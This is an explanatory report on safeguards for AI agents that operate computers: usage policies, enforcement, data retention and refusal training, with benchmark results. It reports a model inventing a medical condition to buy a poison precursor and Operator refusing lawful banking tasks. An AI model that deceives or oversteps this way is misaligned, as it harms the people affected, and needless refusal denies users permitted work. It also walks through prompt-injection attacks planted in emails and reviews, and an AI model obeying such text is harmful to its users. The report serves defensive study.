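# Safeguards on developer access to AI that controls a computer: what they can and cannot prevent

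## How a developer connects a model to a computer, and where harm can enter

Computer use means an AI model operating a browser, desktop or phone through the same interface people use. The model reads screenshots or the text of a page and outputs requests for clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, which other software carries out. Most programs have an on-screen interface, even if they can't be automated any other way, so a model can work on an airline's booking page or in a twenty-year-old accounting package without anyone rewriting either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to such models through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's.

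A model that controls a computer can spend money, send a message or delete a file with a click, so AI companies and their customers use several kinds of safeguard. Usage policies and access limits govern who may use the model this way and for what. Training teaches models to refuse harmful tasks and to ignore instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page. Automatic checks examine screens and proposed actions, people approve the serious steps, and isolated machines limit the damage. The provider, the company that runs the model, operates some of these safeguards, but others exist only if the developer, the person or firm that builds a product on the API, writes the code for them.

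### From beta to ordinary feature

Anthropic was first, with a public beta on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the feature "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and Anthropic advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. The company already expected some people to use the feature for spam, misinformation and fraud.

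OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a web agent it described in *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). Operator was a research preview for subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan in the United States. Subscribers used it directly, not through an outside developer's product, so OpenAI both ran the model and built the system around it. OpenAI released computer-use-preview, a model for outside developers, on 11 March 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Google released its model for developers, a version of Gemini 2.5, in October 2025. Google now lists that model as legacy and steers developers to its Gemini 3 models, which can operate desktops and phones as well as browsers.

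In late 2026 the three companies describe the feature's maturity differently. OpenAI has built computer use into its general models since GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and its *Deprecation notice*, emailed to developers, set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for the old preview model. Anthropic's own API no longer requires a beta header, the line in a request that opts in to an unfinished feature, but the tool is still in beta on Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry. Google still labels its tool a preview, recommends close supervision, and advises against using it for critical decisions, sensitive data or actions where nobody could correct a serious error. Forlini (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, that for most people computer use is still not part of ordinary office work.

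The models have improved quickly, but their published scores should be compared with care because they come from different tests with similar names. The original OSWorld benchmark has an agent operate a real desktop on tasks that take a person a median of about two minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced these with 108 long tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, treats OSWorld 2.0 as a separate and harder test. OSWorld 2.0 also has two kinds of score. Full completion counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint (about 27 per task), while the partial score gives credit for the share passed.

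| Published | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Original OSWorld | 14.9% (22.0% with more steps) |
| January 2025 | Computer-Using Agent | Original OSWorld | 38.1% (people: 72.4%) |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified, a revision of the original | 83.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 20.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 54.8% |
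| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, partial score | 72.6% |

Anthropic and OpenAI reported the two early figures at launch, XLANG Lab's paper gives those for Claude Opus 4.8, and the last comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Claude Opus 4.8 appears close to completing one test but far from completing the other. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score on the subset of long tasks that run without internet access, so it isn't comparable to the 72.4% that people scored on the original OSWorld. A model can pass most of a task's checkpoints and still get the task wrong, so the score also doesn't show what share of the tasks Astra finished. On the same subset, OpenAI lists 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for its own earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

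### One turn of the agent loop

Suppose a small travel firm has built an agent to handle booking requests. A customer emails asking for a return flight from Lisbon to Edinburgh, leaving on 6 May, with one suitcase, for at most 300 euros. A clerk tells the agent to read the email, book the trip on an airline's website and pay with the firm's card. The firm is the developer, and the clerk is the user, the person who gives the finished product its task. The customer is neither, although the booking is for their trip and uses their passport number.

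The firm's code sends the clerk's instruction to the provider, along with a declaration that the model may use a computer. It either attaches a screenshot, as Google has developers do, or waits for the model to request one. The model then returns a structured request, such as a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists 17 such actions, including typing, scrolling, dragging and zooming in on small text. Google's newer models attach a short statement of intent to each action, such as clicking the search box to enter a destination.

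At this point nothing has happened on the airline's website. OpenAI tells developers that the status "completed" on a request for actions means the model has finished writing the request, and the application still has to execute it. The firm's code now either rejects the request or translates it into real mouse and keyboard input on a machine the firm controls. It then captures the new state of the screen and sends that to the model, which requests the next action. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model replies with plain text and no further action, or when the code reaches the developer's limit on the number of turns.

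Booking a flight might take a few dozen actions. Longer office work takes far more. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task.

A model can also request several actions at once. Claude, for example, can return a batch containing a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the developer's code runs in order, stopping at the first failure. A batch could begin harmlessly and have a click on "Pay now" as its third action, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person's approval to check before each action rather than once per turn. OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra write short programs to operate the interface. A single request can then contain loops and conditions, so a firm that wants to inspect it before it runs has to read code.

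### What each party sees and controls

The programmer Simon Willison summed up the arrangement as "You provide the computer", a heading in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024), which he published on the day of Anthropic's beta. In the standard setup, the provider receives the clerk's instruction, the screenshots and whatever the model requests. It can train the model, scan what passes through its servers, refuse a request or close the account. It does not run the machine, and it learns what a click did only from the next screenshot that the firm's code sends. It also knows little about the surroundings, so it cannot tell from a screenshot of a payment form whether the card belongs to the firm.

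The session's screenshots, keystrokes and files are stored in the developer's environment. Anthropic processes the screenshots and action requests as they arrive and applies its ordinary API retention rules to them. If the customer's passport number appears on screen, it reaches the provider even though the provider has no direct access to the firm's computer. OpenAI warns that turning off storage in a request does not stop all retention.

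The developer has the most control. It runs the machine, holds the passwords and payment card, and decides whether each action happens. OpenAI tells developers, "Your application owns the session, permissions, and cleanup." The developer's code can also cause problems even when the model makes no mistakes. For example, if the code shrinks each screenshot before sending it but doesn't scale the model's coordinates back up, the clicks land in the wrong place.

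The clerk may see nothing between giving the instruction and reading a message that the trip is booked. Developers can offer more oversight, as in OpenAI's published booking demonstration, where a person watches the browser, approves the reservation before it goes through, and can take over or stop the run. Whether the clerk has such a view depends on the firm. Anthropic tells developers to inform end users of the risks and get their consent before switching computer use on. OpenAI advises checking the actual result instead of relying on the model's final answer, which in this case means opening the airline's confirmation and reading the date.

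OpenAI introduced an exception to this division of labor on 29 September 2026, when it began offering a browser that it hosts itself. The browser is part of its *Agents API*, a service in public beta in which OpenAI also runs the agent loop. The developer's application still handles sign-in and approves access to websites. A firm that chooses this option gives OpenAI much of the control and visibility the firm would otherwise have kept. Other firms rent a browser or desktop from a specialist host, which adds a fourth party with its own data policy.

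### Misuse, prompt injection and mistakes

Harm can enter this setup by three routes, and the travel agent is exposed to all of them.

Misuse is harm that the developer or the user deliberately asks for. The clerk might tell the agent to pay with card details left in a former customer's file, or the firm itself might have the agent make hundreds of bookings under stolen names. In either case the model does what it was told to do, so any sign of trouble is in the instruction, and often there is none. "Pay with the card in this document" is an ordinary request in a travel office, and only someone who knows whose card it is can object.

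In prompt injection, the user becomes the victim. Somebody else plants instructions in content that the model reads, and the model may follow them as if the clerk had given them, because the task and the content reach it through the same input. The sender of an email could hide a command to forward a passport scan to an outside address, and so could anyone who can put text on a page the agent visits, such as someone who writes a hotel review. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the developer's instructions. The customer's email is harder to handle than a random web page because the clerk has told the agent to act on it. The model has to take the dates and budget from the message while ignoring anything else in it that reads like an order.

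Even when nobody intends harm, the model can cause it by making mistakes. An agent might read 6/5 as 5 June when the user meant 6 May, and buy a non-refundable plane ticket. Or it might assume that its first click on a slow payment page failed and click again, so the firm pays twice. When OpenAI launched Operator, it said such errors could range from a typo in an email to buying the wrong item to permanently deleting an important document. Anthropic's current guidance lists invented click coordinates, lower reliability when a task spans several applications, and a tendency to assume an action worked without checking.

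The long tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* best show how these mistakes arise. The agents handled individual buttons and menus well. They failed by losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived partway through, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping the final check. They spent under 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own errors. A second email moving the customer's departure by a day is the sort of information they missed. An agent that booked the right route, airline and suitcase on the wrong date would earn a respectable partial score, but the customer couldn't use the ticket.

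Newer models seem to be more careful. On an internal OpenAI benchmark of computer-use tasks, where lower scores are better, OpenAI reports 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke misbehavior, so these scores are not estimates of how often things go wrong in a travel office, but the drop between the two OpenAI models is still large.

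OpenAI's 2025 scheme counted prompt injection as a kind of model mistake, since in both cases the model does something the user did not intend. That is a fair description of the model's behavior, but it is less useful for judging safeguards, because prompt injection is deliberate. A firm whose agent misreads one date in a thousand can estimate the harm and perhaps accept it. But an attacker who tries a thousand emails and finds one that works will send it again, to every firm that uses the same agent.

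All three routes can end in the same request from the model, a left click on the "Pay" button. To tell the routes apart, a checker would need to know the clerk's instruction, the full text of the email and whose card is on the form. The provider will usually have the first two.

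## Usage policies, access limits and account enforcement

Usage policies are the terms that set out what customers may do with a model. They apply before an agent makes its first click, but they are easy to overrate because having a rule doesn't ensure that violations are detected or punished. For example, a travel clerk who has an agent pay with a former customer's card breaks the provider's rule against fraud, and the provider may never find out. If it did, the sanction would be loss of access to the model, which would affect the whole firm because the firm holds the account.

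### What the providers forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including both companies that build on the API and the people who use what they build. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. Anthropic holds customers responsible for their agents, including "actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems".

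Most of the banned uses would be just as wrong if a person did them without AI. They include breaking into accounts, phishing, spam, fake reviews, forged documents and tracking people without their consent. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help page older than the current policy, gives examples closer to computer use, such as click farming, rigging online polls and filing abuse reports in bulk. It also lists unauthorized payments, which covers the case of the clerk and the old card.

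Anthropic bars customers from using Claude to get around the "guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", a rule that could cover ordinary behavior. If an airline's terms prohibit automated booking, a travel firm whose agent books there may break this rule with every ticket it buys, even though nobody loses any money. Anthropic is unlikely to spot this from screenshots of a booking page, and the airline is better placed to object.

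OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, similarly ban fraud, spam, impersonation and breaking into other people's systems. OpenAI also prohibits "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and it counts transactions and form submissions as actions. The sensitive areas include credit, employment, housing, insurance, medicine and migration. Booking a holiday flight wouldn't normally fall under this rule, but if the travel firm's agent also submitted visa applications, a person would probably have to review them.

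Anthropic's review requirement depends more on who makes the decision than on what action the model takes. A qualified person must review the model's recommendations in eleven areas, from legal advice to hiring, before anyone relies on them. The requirement doesn't apply when the model only carries out a decision that a person has already made. For example, a manager who has turned down a job applicant can have Claude click "Reject" in the recruitment software. A manager who asks Claude to go through the applications and reject the weak ones has to review its choices first, even though Claude would click the same button.

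Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) predates Google's first computer-use model for developers by ten months, and it opens with a list of content that people may not generate or distribute. Google's rules about agents are instead in its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which make the developer "solely responsible for the actions and tasks performed by the service" and include the rule "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation."

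Those requests come from Google's own checks. When a check marks a proposed click as risky, the developer's application must ask the user before carrying it out. Google's *Computer Use model and tool*, a guide for cloud customers, repeats the ban beside its sample code. Google needs a contract term because the question appears in the developer's application, where Google can't see whether a person answers it.

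Rules for consumer products can be stricter than those for developers. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) barred users from automating stock trading with the agent. The company's current general policy instead lists financial activities among the areas that need human review.

### What users and customers have to be told

A single sentence in Anthropic's technical documentation covers developers' duty to warn end users and get their consent. Anthropic leaves the wording of the warning to the developer. A useful warning for the travel clerk would explain that the agent may obey instructions hidden in a customer's email and that the provider receives whatever appears on the screen.

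The clerk can't consent for the customer, whose passport number may be on that screen. Anthropic's policy protects the customer in other ways, by banning the sharing of personal information in breach of privacy law and by requiring any consumer-facing agent that communicates directly with outside users to disclose that it is an AI. If the firm's agent chatted with the customer about dates, the firm would have to disclose this at the start of the session or in the product's interface. It wouldn't have to do so for an agent that only reads the customer's email and fills in a form.

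Google's free tier is a poor fit for agents that control a computer. Google uses what developers submit there to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it, so developers must not submit sensitive, confidential or personal information. An agent that sends screenshots of a travel firm's inbox would break that rule almost immediately. Google does not use content from its paid services to improve its products, and in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom it applies the paid tier's data terms to free use too.

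### How providers detect a breach

In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began to rely on a mix of automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its usage policies. All three companies now describe this kind of monitoring.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists the company's automated methods, which include classifiers (separate models that label content), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known prohibited material. Staff may review whatever these systems flag, and outsiders can report violations. Google automatically scans use of the Gemini API and may refer a project that keeps looking suspicious to authorized employees. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team that runs detection, and filters that block some outputs in real time. It tells customers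 that triggering a filter doesn't by itself mean they have broken the policy.

Some breaches are easiest to detect from evidence outside the conversation. Anthropic bans automated account creation, paying with stolen cards and coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. A screenshot is unlikely to reveal any of these, but sign-up and billing records might. Google collects billing history, IP addresses, device identifiers and records of which safety filters a customer has triggered. These records could link accounts that otherwise look unrelated, although Google says only that it needs them to run the service.

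Reports from the public probably help less with computer use than with chatbots. A person who gets an abusive message from a chatbot knows that an AI was involved. The former customer in the travel example would find an unexpected airline charge on a bank statement, with nothing to connect it to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and would call the bank.

Resellers make detection harder still, because the provider sees the reseller's account and may know little about the people using it. Under a rule that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI must review and approve any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model for its features, like the travel agent, doesn't need approval. Anthropic bans unauthorized resale, including services that misrepresent which product or client is in use.

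### Warnings, restrictions and bans

A customer who breaks the rules mainly risks losing access. If Anthropic even suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close their account. OpenAI has similar sanctions. It considers how serious the violation was and whether the customer has broken the rules before, and it reverses the sanction if an appeal succeeds.

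Google can impose broader penalties because it also provides many other services. It warns that repeated violations may lead to restrictions on a person's entire Google account. For business customers, a 2025 version of Google's cloud documentation describes a slower process in which Google may first ask the customer for an explanation. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or keeps recurring, Google may suspend the customer's access to its AI platform or its cloud services. A firm that runs its website and databases on Google Cloud could therefore lose those as well as the model.

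Sanctions can also affect people who did nothing wrong. A provider that traces a fraudulent payment to the travel firm's account may be unable to tell which clerk gave the instruction. If it closes the account, every clerk loses access to the agent. The firm therefore has a reason to keep its own records. Google advises developers to log prompts, screenshots and every action their code carries out.

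Anthropic forbids banned customers from returning through a new account, another existing account or someone else's account. To enforce this, it has to recognize them. None of the three companies' general terms describes an identity check for ordinary API access. Google requires developers to be at least 18 and to have an active billing account for its paid API. The billing account gives some evidence of who the customer is.

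OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how quickly they enforce their usage policies. OpenAI aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline. Neither company's policy pages state how many accounts have been banned or how much time typically passes between a misuse and a ban. The delay matters a great deal with computer use because the agent has already made the payment or sent the emails by the time a reviewer opens the case, so a ban can only prevent later misuse.

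Cases of misuse lead to changes in the rules. Anthropic (2025) announced a policy update, effective September 2025, in response to the growing abilities of agents, including its own computer-use tool. It named large-scale abuse, malware and cyberattacks as new risks and cited its first threat intelligence report, from March 2025. The update added a section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure. Hacking was already illegal, so the main effect was to spell out the grounds for a ban.

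### Which abilities require special access

For a few dangerous abilities, providers vet customers in advance instead of trying to catch misuse afterward. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own safety framework. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

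OpenAI decided to release Astra but to restrict its most advanced security work to a small group of testers at first. Defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, part of a program called Daybreak. Some customers therefore have fewer limits than others on what they can get the same model to do. OpenAI's published exploit-writing scores for Astra, for example, come from the Daybreak Blue version, so an ordinary developer shouldn't expect the same help.

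OpenAI also tightens the limits on accounts it considers higher risk. The model refuses a broader range of security requests from these accounts, and monitoring takes in more context. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it rates accounts.

Anthropic's customers can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which help people whose legitimate work looks dangerous. For example, Anthropic's policy allows security testers to probe a system with its owner's permission, but the company's real-time filters may still block the work. Anthropic also offers Claude Fable for general use but limits Claude Mythos to vetted organizations. Google may require approval for applications that use less restrictive safety settings.

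Developers need none of this for ordinary clicking and typing. They can enable Anthropic's tool by adding one entry to a request. *Computer use*, OpenAI's guide for developers, also begins with enabling a tool and includes no application step, though it tells developers to follow the usage policy and business terms. Someone who wants an agent to make bookings under stolen names therefore needs no special access.

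There is a reasonable case for drawing the line there. Few people can find an unknown flaw in a well-protected browser, so a model that can do so gives an attacker a rare ability. Almost anyone can fill in a form, and restricting form-filling to vetted customers would shut out most of the legitimate businesses that want computer use. But an agent can fill in forms by the thousand, and spam, fake reviews and bulk bookings depend on that volume. For those harms, providers have to rely on monitoring accounts and on the safeguards that operate during the task.

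### What providers keep, and for how long

A provider can scan a screenshot as it arrives and then delete it. But it needs to keep a record if it wants a person to investigate a suspicious session, or if it wants to notice that two hundred unremarkable bookings each used a different stolen name. OpenAI made Astra's safeguards better at using context across conversations, which requires keeping some information from earlier ones.

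Customers often want providers to keep less of their data, and some negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor outputs after the model replies. Companies that handle medical or financial records have good reasons to ask for this. But the provider then has little data to review if a complaint arrives a week later, so it has to rely much more on checks made while the task runs.

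For Claude, the retention period depends on the model and where the customer buys it. Computer use falls under Anthropic's ordinary API rules, but some models have their own retention period. Google lists a period of up to 30 days for prompts and responses when its cloud customers use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Fable is the general-use model, so the period applies to ordinary businesses as well as the vetted organizations that use Mythos. It may differ for firms that use a later Claude model or buy directly from Anthropic, so they would need to check their own terms.

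Google may also keep different records for the same Gemini model, depending on which of its services a developer uses. On the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs for 55 days to monitor abuse. Google's 2025 cloud documentation set a limit of 30 days for prompts that its systems had flagged, and customers could ask to opt out of this logging altogether.

Longer retention reduces privacy for people who never chose to use an AI. The accompanying context in a computer-use request presumably includes screenshots. If so, a customer's passport number could stay on Google's servers for almost two months after a booking.

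### Do policies bind only the honest?

One argument against usage policies is that they burden honest developers without deterring criminals. Someone planning card fraud has already decided to break the law, so a usage policy is unlikely to change their mind.

The usual defense of usage policies, that they give the provider grounds to act, is largely right for bans. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else, so it can act before there is a conviction or even a complaint. The effect of a ban depends on the crime. A spammer who needs an agent to run for weeks loses a lot if the account closes on the second day, while a clerk who wanted to make one payment with a stolen card loses almost nothing.

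Contract claims are a weaker deterrent. To sue a customer, a provider has to know who the customer is, show a loss, and expect the customer to be able to pay. OpenAI's policy mentions "other penalties" besides loss of access but doesn't specify them. The terms that make developers responsible for their agents seem more useful as a defense if someone harmed by an agent makes a claim against Google or Anthropic. They do less for the former customer whose card the clerk used. That person has no contract with the provider and would normally turn to the bank or the travel firm.

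Many breaches are likely to come from people who aren't criminals. A developer whose users complain about constant pop-ups might be tempted to have the software approve Google's confirmation requests automatically. A recruiter in a hurry might let the model reject applicants whose applications no person has read. Neither is trying to hurt anyone, and both have a business to lose, so a clear rule backed by the threat of losing the account has a fair chance of stopping them. Policies probably prevent more harm among careless firms than among fraudsters, though the companies' policy pages contain no figures that would confirm or refute this.

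These measures offer almost no protection against prompt injection, because someone who hides instructions in a hotel review may have no account for the provider to suspend. Enforcement could even penalize the victim. If the planted text makes the travel firm's agent send passport scans to a stranger, the provider's records show the firm's account leaking personal data, and under Anthropic's policy the firm is responsible for what its agent does. The firm could explain what happened or appeal, but it would need to have saved the page its agent read.

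## Training models to refuse harmful tasks

Providers train models to refuse some requests, so developers get this safeguard with every API call and write no code for it. A model refuses by replying in plain text, for example that it can't help with a purchase, instead of carrying out the request. That reply ends the agent loop.

A chatbot that drafts a threatening letter can detect the threat in its text and withhold the letter. Harm is harder to detect when a model controls a computer, because it comes from what the clicks do. A click on "Submit" is the same output whether it sends a tax return or a false abuse report, and most of the steps before it look ordinary too.

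The timing of a refusal also matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. An agent that refuses to post its twelfth fake review has already posted eleven, whereas a chatbot that stops halfway through a threatening letter leaves only an unfinished letter.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the company's first web agent, separates a task (the user's goal) from the actions that carry it out. Buying shoes is a task, while opening the checkout page and paying are actions. OpenAI rated both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It trained Operator to refuse tasks it considered unsafe and to ask the user before taking risky actions.

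### What the model can judge

A model can use the request, the screen and the session history to decide whether to refuse. Sometimes the request alone is enough. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks Operator to order two chemicals to a home address, and Operator replies that it can't help with transactions involving regulated substances.

What is on the screen can show that a task may be harmful when the request alone does not. For example, a user may ask the agent to finish filling in a form that turns out to be a loan application in somebody else's name. Earlier messages can matter too. A request to file forty complaints against a restaurant looks worse if the user has mentioned owning the restaurant next door.

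OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains for Astra on tests of this last skill in conversations about self-harm and violence, where the user's intent is clear only from the conversation as a whole. An agent faces a similar problem when the evidence builds up across a dozen screens.

The model can't verify who is asking or whether what they say about themselves is true. A user may say they own the server, the client agreed, or the card on file is theirs. The travel clerk who pays with a former customer's card could add "she said it's fine", and nothing on the screen would contradict it.

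Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in an automated behavioral audit, Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization and cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, so these tendencies probably matter to ordinary developers too.

The right amount of trust is hard to set. A model can verify almost none of the claims users make, so it would be useless if it rejected every claim it couldn't verify. Most people who say they have permission presumably do, but a dishonest user can easily say the same thing.

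### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on harms specific to agents, such as buying illegal goods. The harmful request came either at the start of the conversation or partway through. Operator refused 97% of tasks involving illicit activities, 97% of those involving prohibited transactions, and all searches for sensitive personal data. OpenAI cautioned that even a perfect score in testing wouldn't guarantee the same performance in real use.

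Operator also refused some lawful tasks, including banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, because OpenAI thought a mistake would do the user too much harm. It refused 94% of these tasks in a test on synthetic examples.

In a September 2026 test of computer use, Anthropic gave each model graphical and command-line tools in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and asked it to carry out 112 harmful tasks. The tasks covered surveillance and unauthorized data collection, producing and distributing harmful content, and abuse at scale. A separate test gave Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones on sensitive security topics, each run ten times.

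| Model | Harmful computer tasks refused | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85.7% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.7% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 90.7% | 99.0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's refusal rates as comparable to those of recent Claude models. On computer use, its rate is comparable to those of Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, but it failed to refuse the equivalent of 16 of the 112 tasks, more than twice as many as Opus 5, which failed to refuse seven.

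Of the four models, Opus 5 was the best at refusing harmful computer tasks but the worst at refusing malicious coding requests. A developer therefore can't take a model's good refusal score in one setting as evidence of how it will behave in another.

Anthropic ran both tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the scores measure only the model's own behavior. They don't measure whether a model that agreed to a harmful task could have finished it. They also don't cover Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

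Developers should also know which instructions the model was given during a test. A system prompt is the standing text that a model reads before the user's first message. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful conversations. A developer who builds on the API writes the system prompt and may leave such instructions out.

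To measure how much damage a model could do without refusal training, Anthropic had a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, which had reduced training against harmful behavior, run influence campaigns on simulated social media platforms. The model could create accounts, post and track results, and had to keep a campaign going for several weeks despite account bans and rate limits. It tried to depress turnout for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions within a country in the other.

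Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels. At the hardest level, the variant's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for the equivalent version of Opus 5. The fully trained models refused both jobs.

Anthropic calls the evidence on dangerous manipulation inconclusive, because scores on the test are near the maximum and Claude simulated the people targeted. That is a fair reservation about persuasion, but it matters less for posting, handling accounts and recovering from bans, which the model did well and a spammer would also need to do. For a campaign as blatant as these two, refusal training determines whether the model runs it or declines.

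OpenAI now reports a "safe completion" score, which measures whether a model's response and actions stay within policy, rather than only whether it refused. A model can therefore also pass by doing the acceptable part of a job. OpenAI tested Astra's agentic behavior on conversations representative of difficult cases from real use, including some where the model could act through connected services. It found that Astra recognized harm and avoided harmful actions better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

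A refusal rate also usually describes one attempt, and a person whose request fails can try again. A model that refuses 86% of the time would refuse all of five independent attempts less than half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that recognizes a harmful task once will often recognize it again. OpenAI accounts for repetition in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusal training. The attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this measure.

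### The cost of refusing too much

A model that refused everything would score 100% on every test of refusing harmful tasks, so a developer also needs to know how often a model refuses legitimate requests (over-refusal).

Training a model to refuse harmful tasks can make it refuse harmless ones too. OpenAI tuned Operator to be especially cautious, and it avoided over-refusal on only 55% of the prompts that tested for it, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. The prompts came from ChatGPT's standard tests and were chosen to provoke refusals, so this doesn't mean that Operator refused nearly half of its users' tasks. Still, a travel firm would soon look for another model if its agent refused even a few percent of ordinary bookings.

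Over-refusal does the most harm with dual-use requests, which can serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, website owners routinely scan their own sites for security flaws, but an attacker can use the same scan to prepare a break-in. Anthropic's coding test included such requests among the permitted ones, and Mythos 5.1 completed 98.4% of them. No comparable test of permitted requests has been published for the 112 computer tasks, so Opus 5's lead on those tasks could come from better judgment or simply from more caution.

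Making a newer model safer doesn't always make it refuse more harmless requests. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. Anthropic had a more mixed result in June 2026 with Sonnet 5, which refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless requests. Sonnet 5 also tended to raise concerns earlier, for instance by asking what something was for before starting to make it. That is the best time for an agent to object, because it hasn't done anything yet.

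### Misuse in real phone apps

The companies' own tests mostly take place in simulations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, instead used physical phones and 27 commercial apps. They wrote 144 misuse tasks based on six laws and regulations and 34 official sources on actual violations, tied each task to the rule it broke, and then produced 1,381 variations. The instructions used plain language and no jailbreaks.

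The researchers ran three kinds of test. In the first, the model saw the phone's home screen and a harmful instruction, and they recorded whether it refused immediately. In the second, it predicted each next action in a sequence that a person had recorded. In the third, five models carried out 50 tasks on a real phone while a reviewer checked every action before it ran and blocked the final harmful one, such as the tap that would publish an insult.

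On the phone, the five models completed an average of 68.8% of the tasks. The researchers also asked some of the models whether each of the 144 original tasks was harmful, and why.

| Model | Judged the task harmful when asked | Refused at the first step | Refused on a real phone | Completed on a real phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 96.5% | 37.9% | 76% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 4.4% | 14% | 86% |
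| Seed-2.0-Pro | 82.6% | 7.5% | 20% | 78% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68.8% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 60.4% | 0% | 0% | 96% |

Sun and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns a safety awareness–execution gap. A model could explain that a task was harmful when asked about it, but start carrying it out when given the same task as an instruction. In two of the open models, GUI-Owl and UI-TARS, internal features associated with harmful content were much less active when the task came as an instruction than when it came as a question. The researchers suggest that later training to operate screens may have weakened the models' earlier safety training, or that refusals learned in question-and-answer form may carry over poorly to actions.

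The commercial models refused harassment tasks more often than tasks involving deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 32.4% of harassment tasks at the first step but only 5.9% of tasks that involved spreading false information. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks. Harassment is easier to detect because the insult appears in the instruction, while a scam can look like any other message with a contact number.

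The case in the paper's title came from a separate purchasing trial. Claude Opus 4.8 was trying to buy a precursor for a highly toxic substance when the shop asked for a prescription. Nobody had told the model to lie, but it invented a medical condition, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid. GPT-5.4-medium, which had refused 38 of the 50 phone tasks, also went ahead with dangerous combinations of purchases in this trial.

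These results are alarming, but the headline rates depend on how misuse is defined. Sun and colleagues count a task as misuse if its outcome breaks one of their chosen regulations. Besides fraud and threats, this includes advocating against marriage and childbearing, and flaunting wealth to provoke comparison, both of which are lawful in many countries. That group makes up 11.6% of the original tasks. Posting a boast about a new car and buying poison would both count as misuse under this definition, though they are different kinds of failure.

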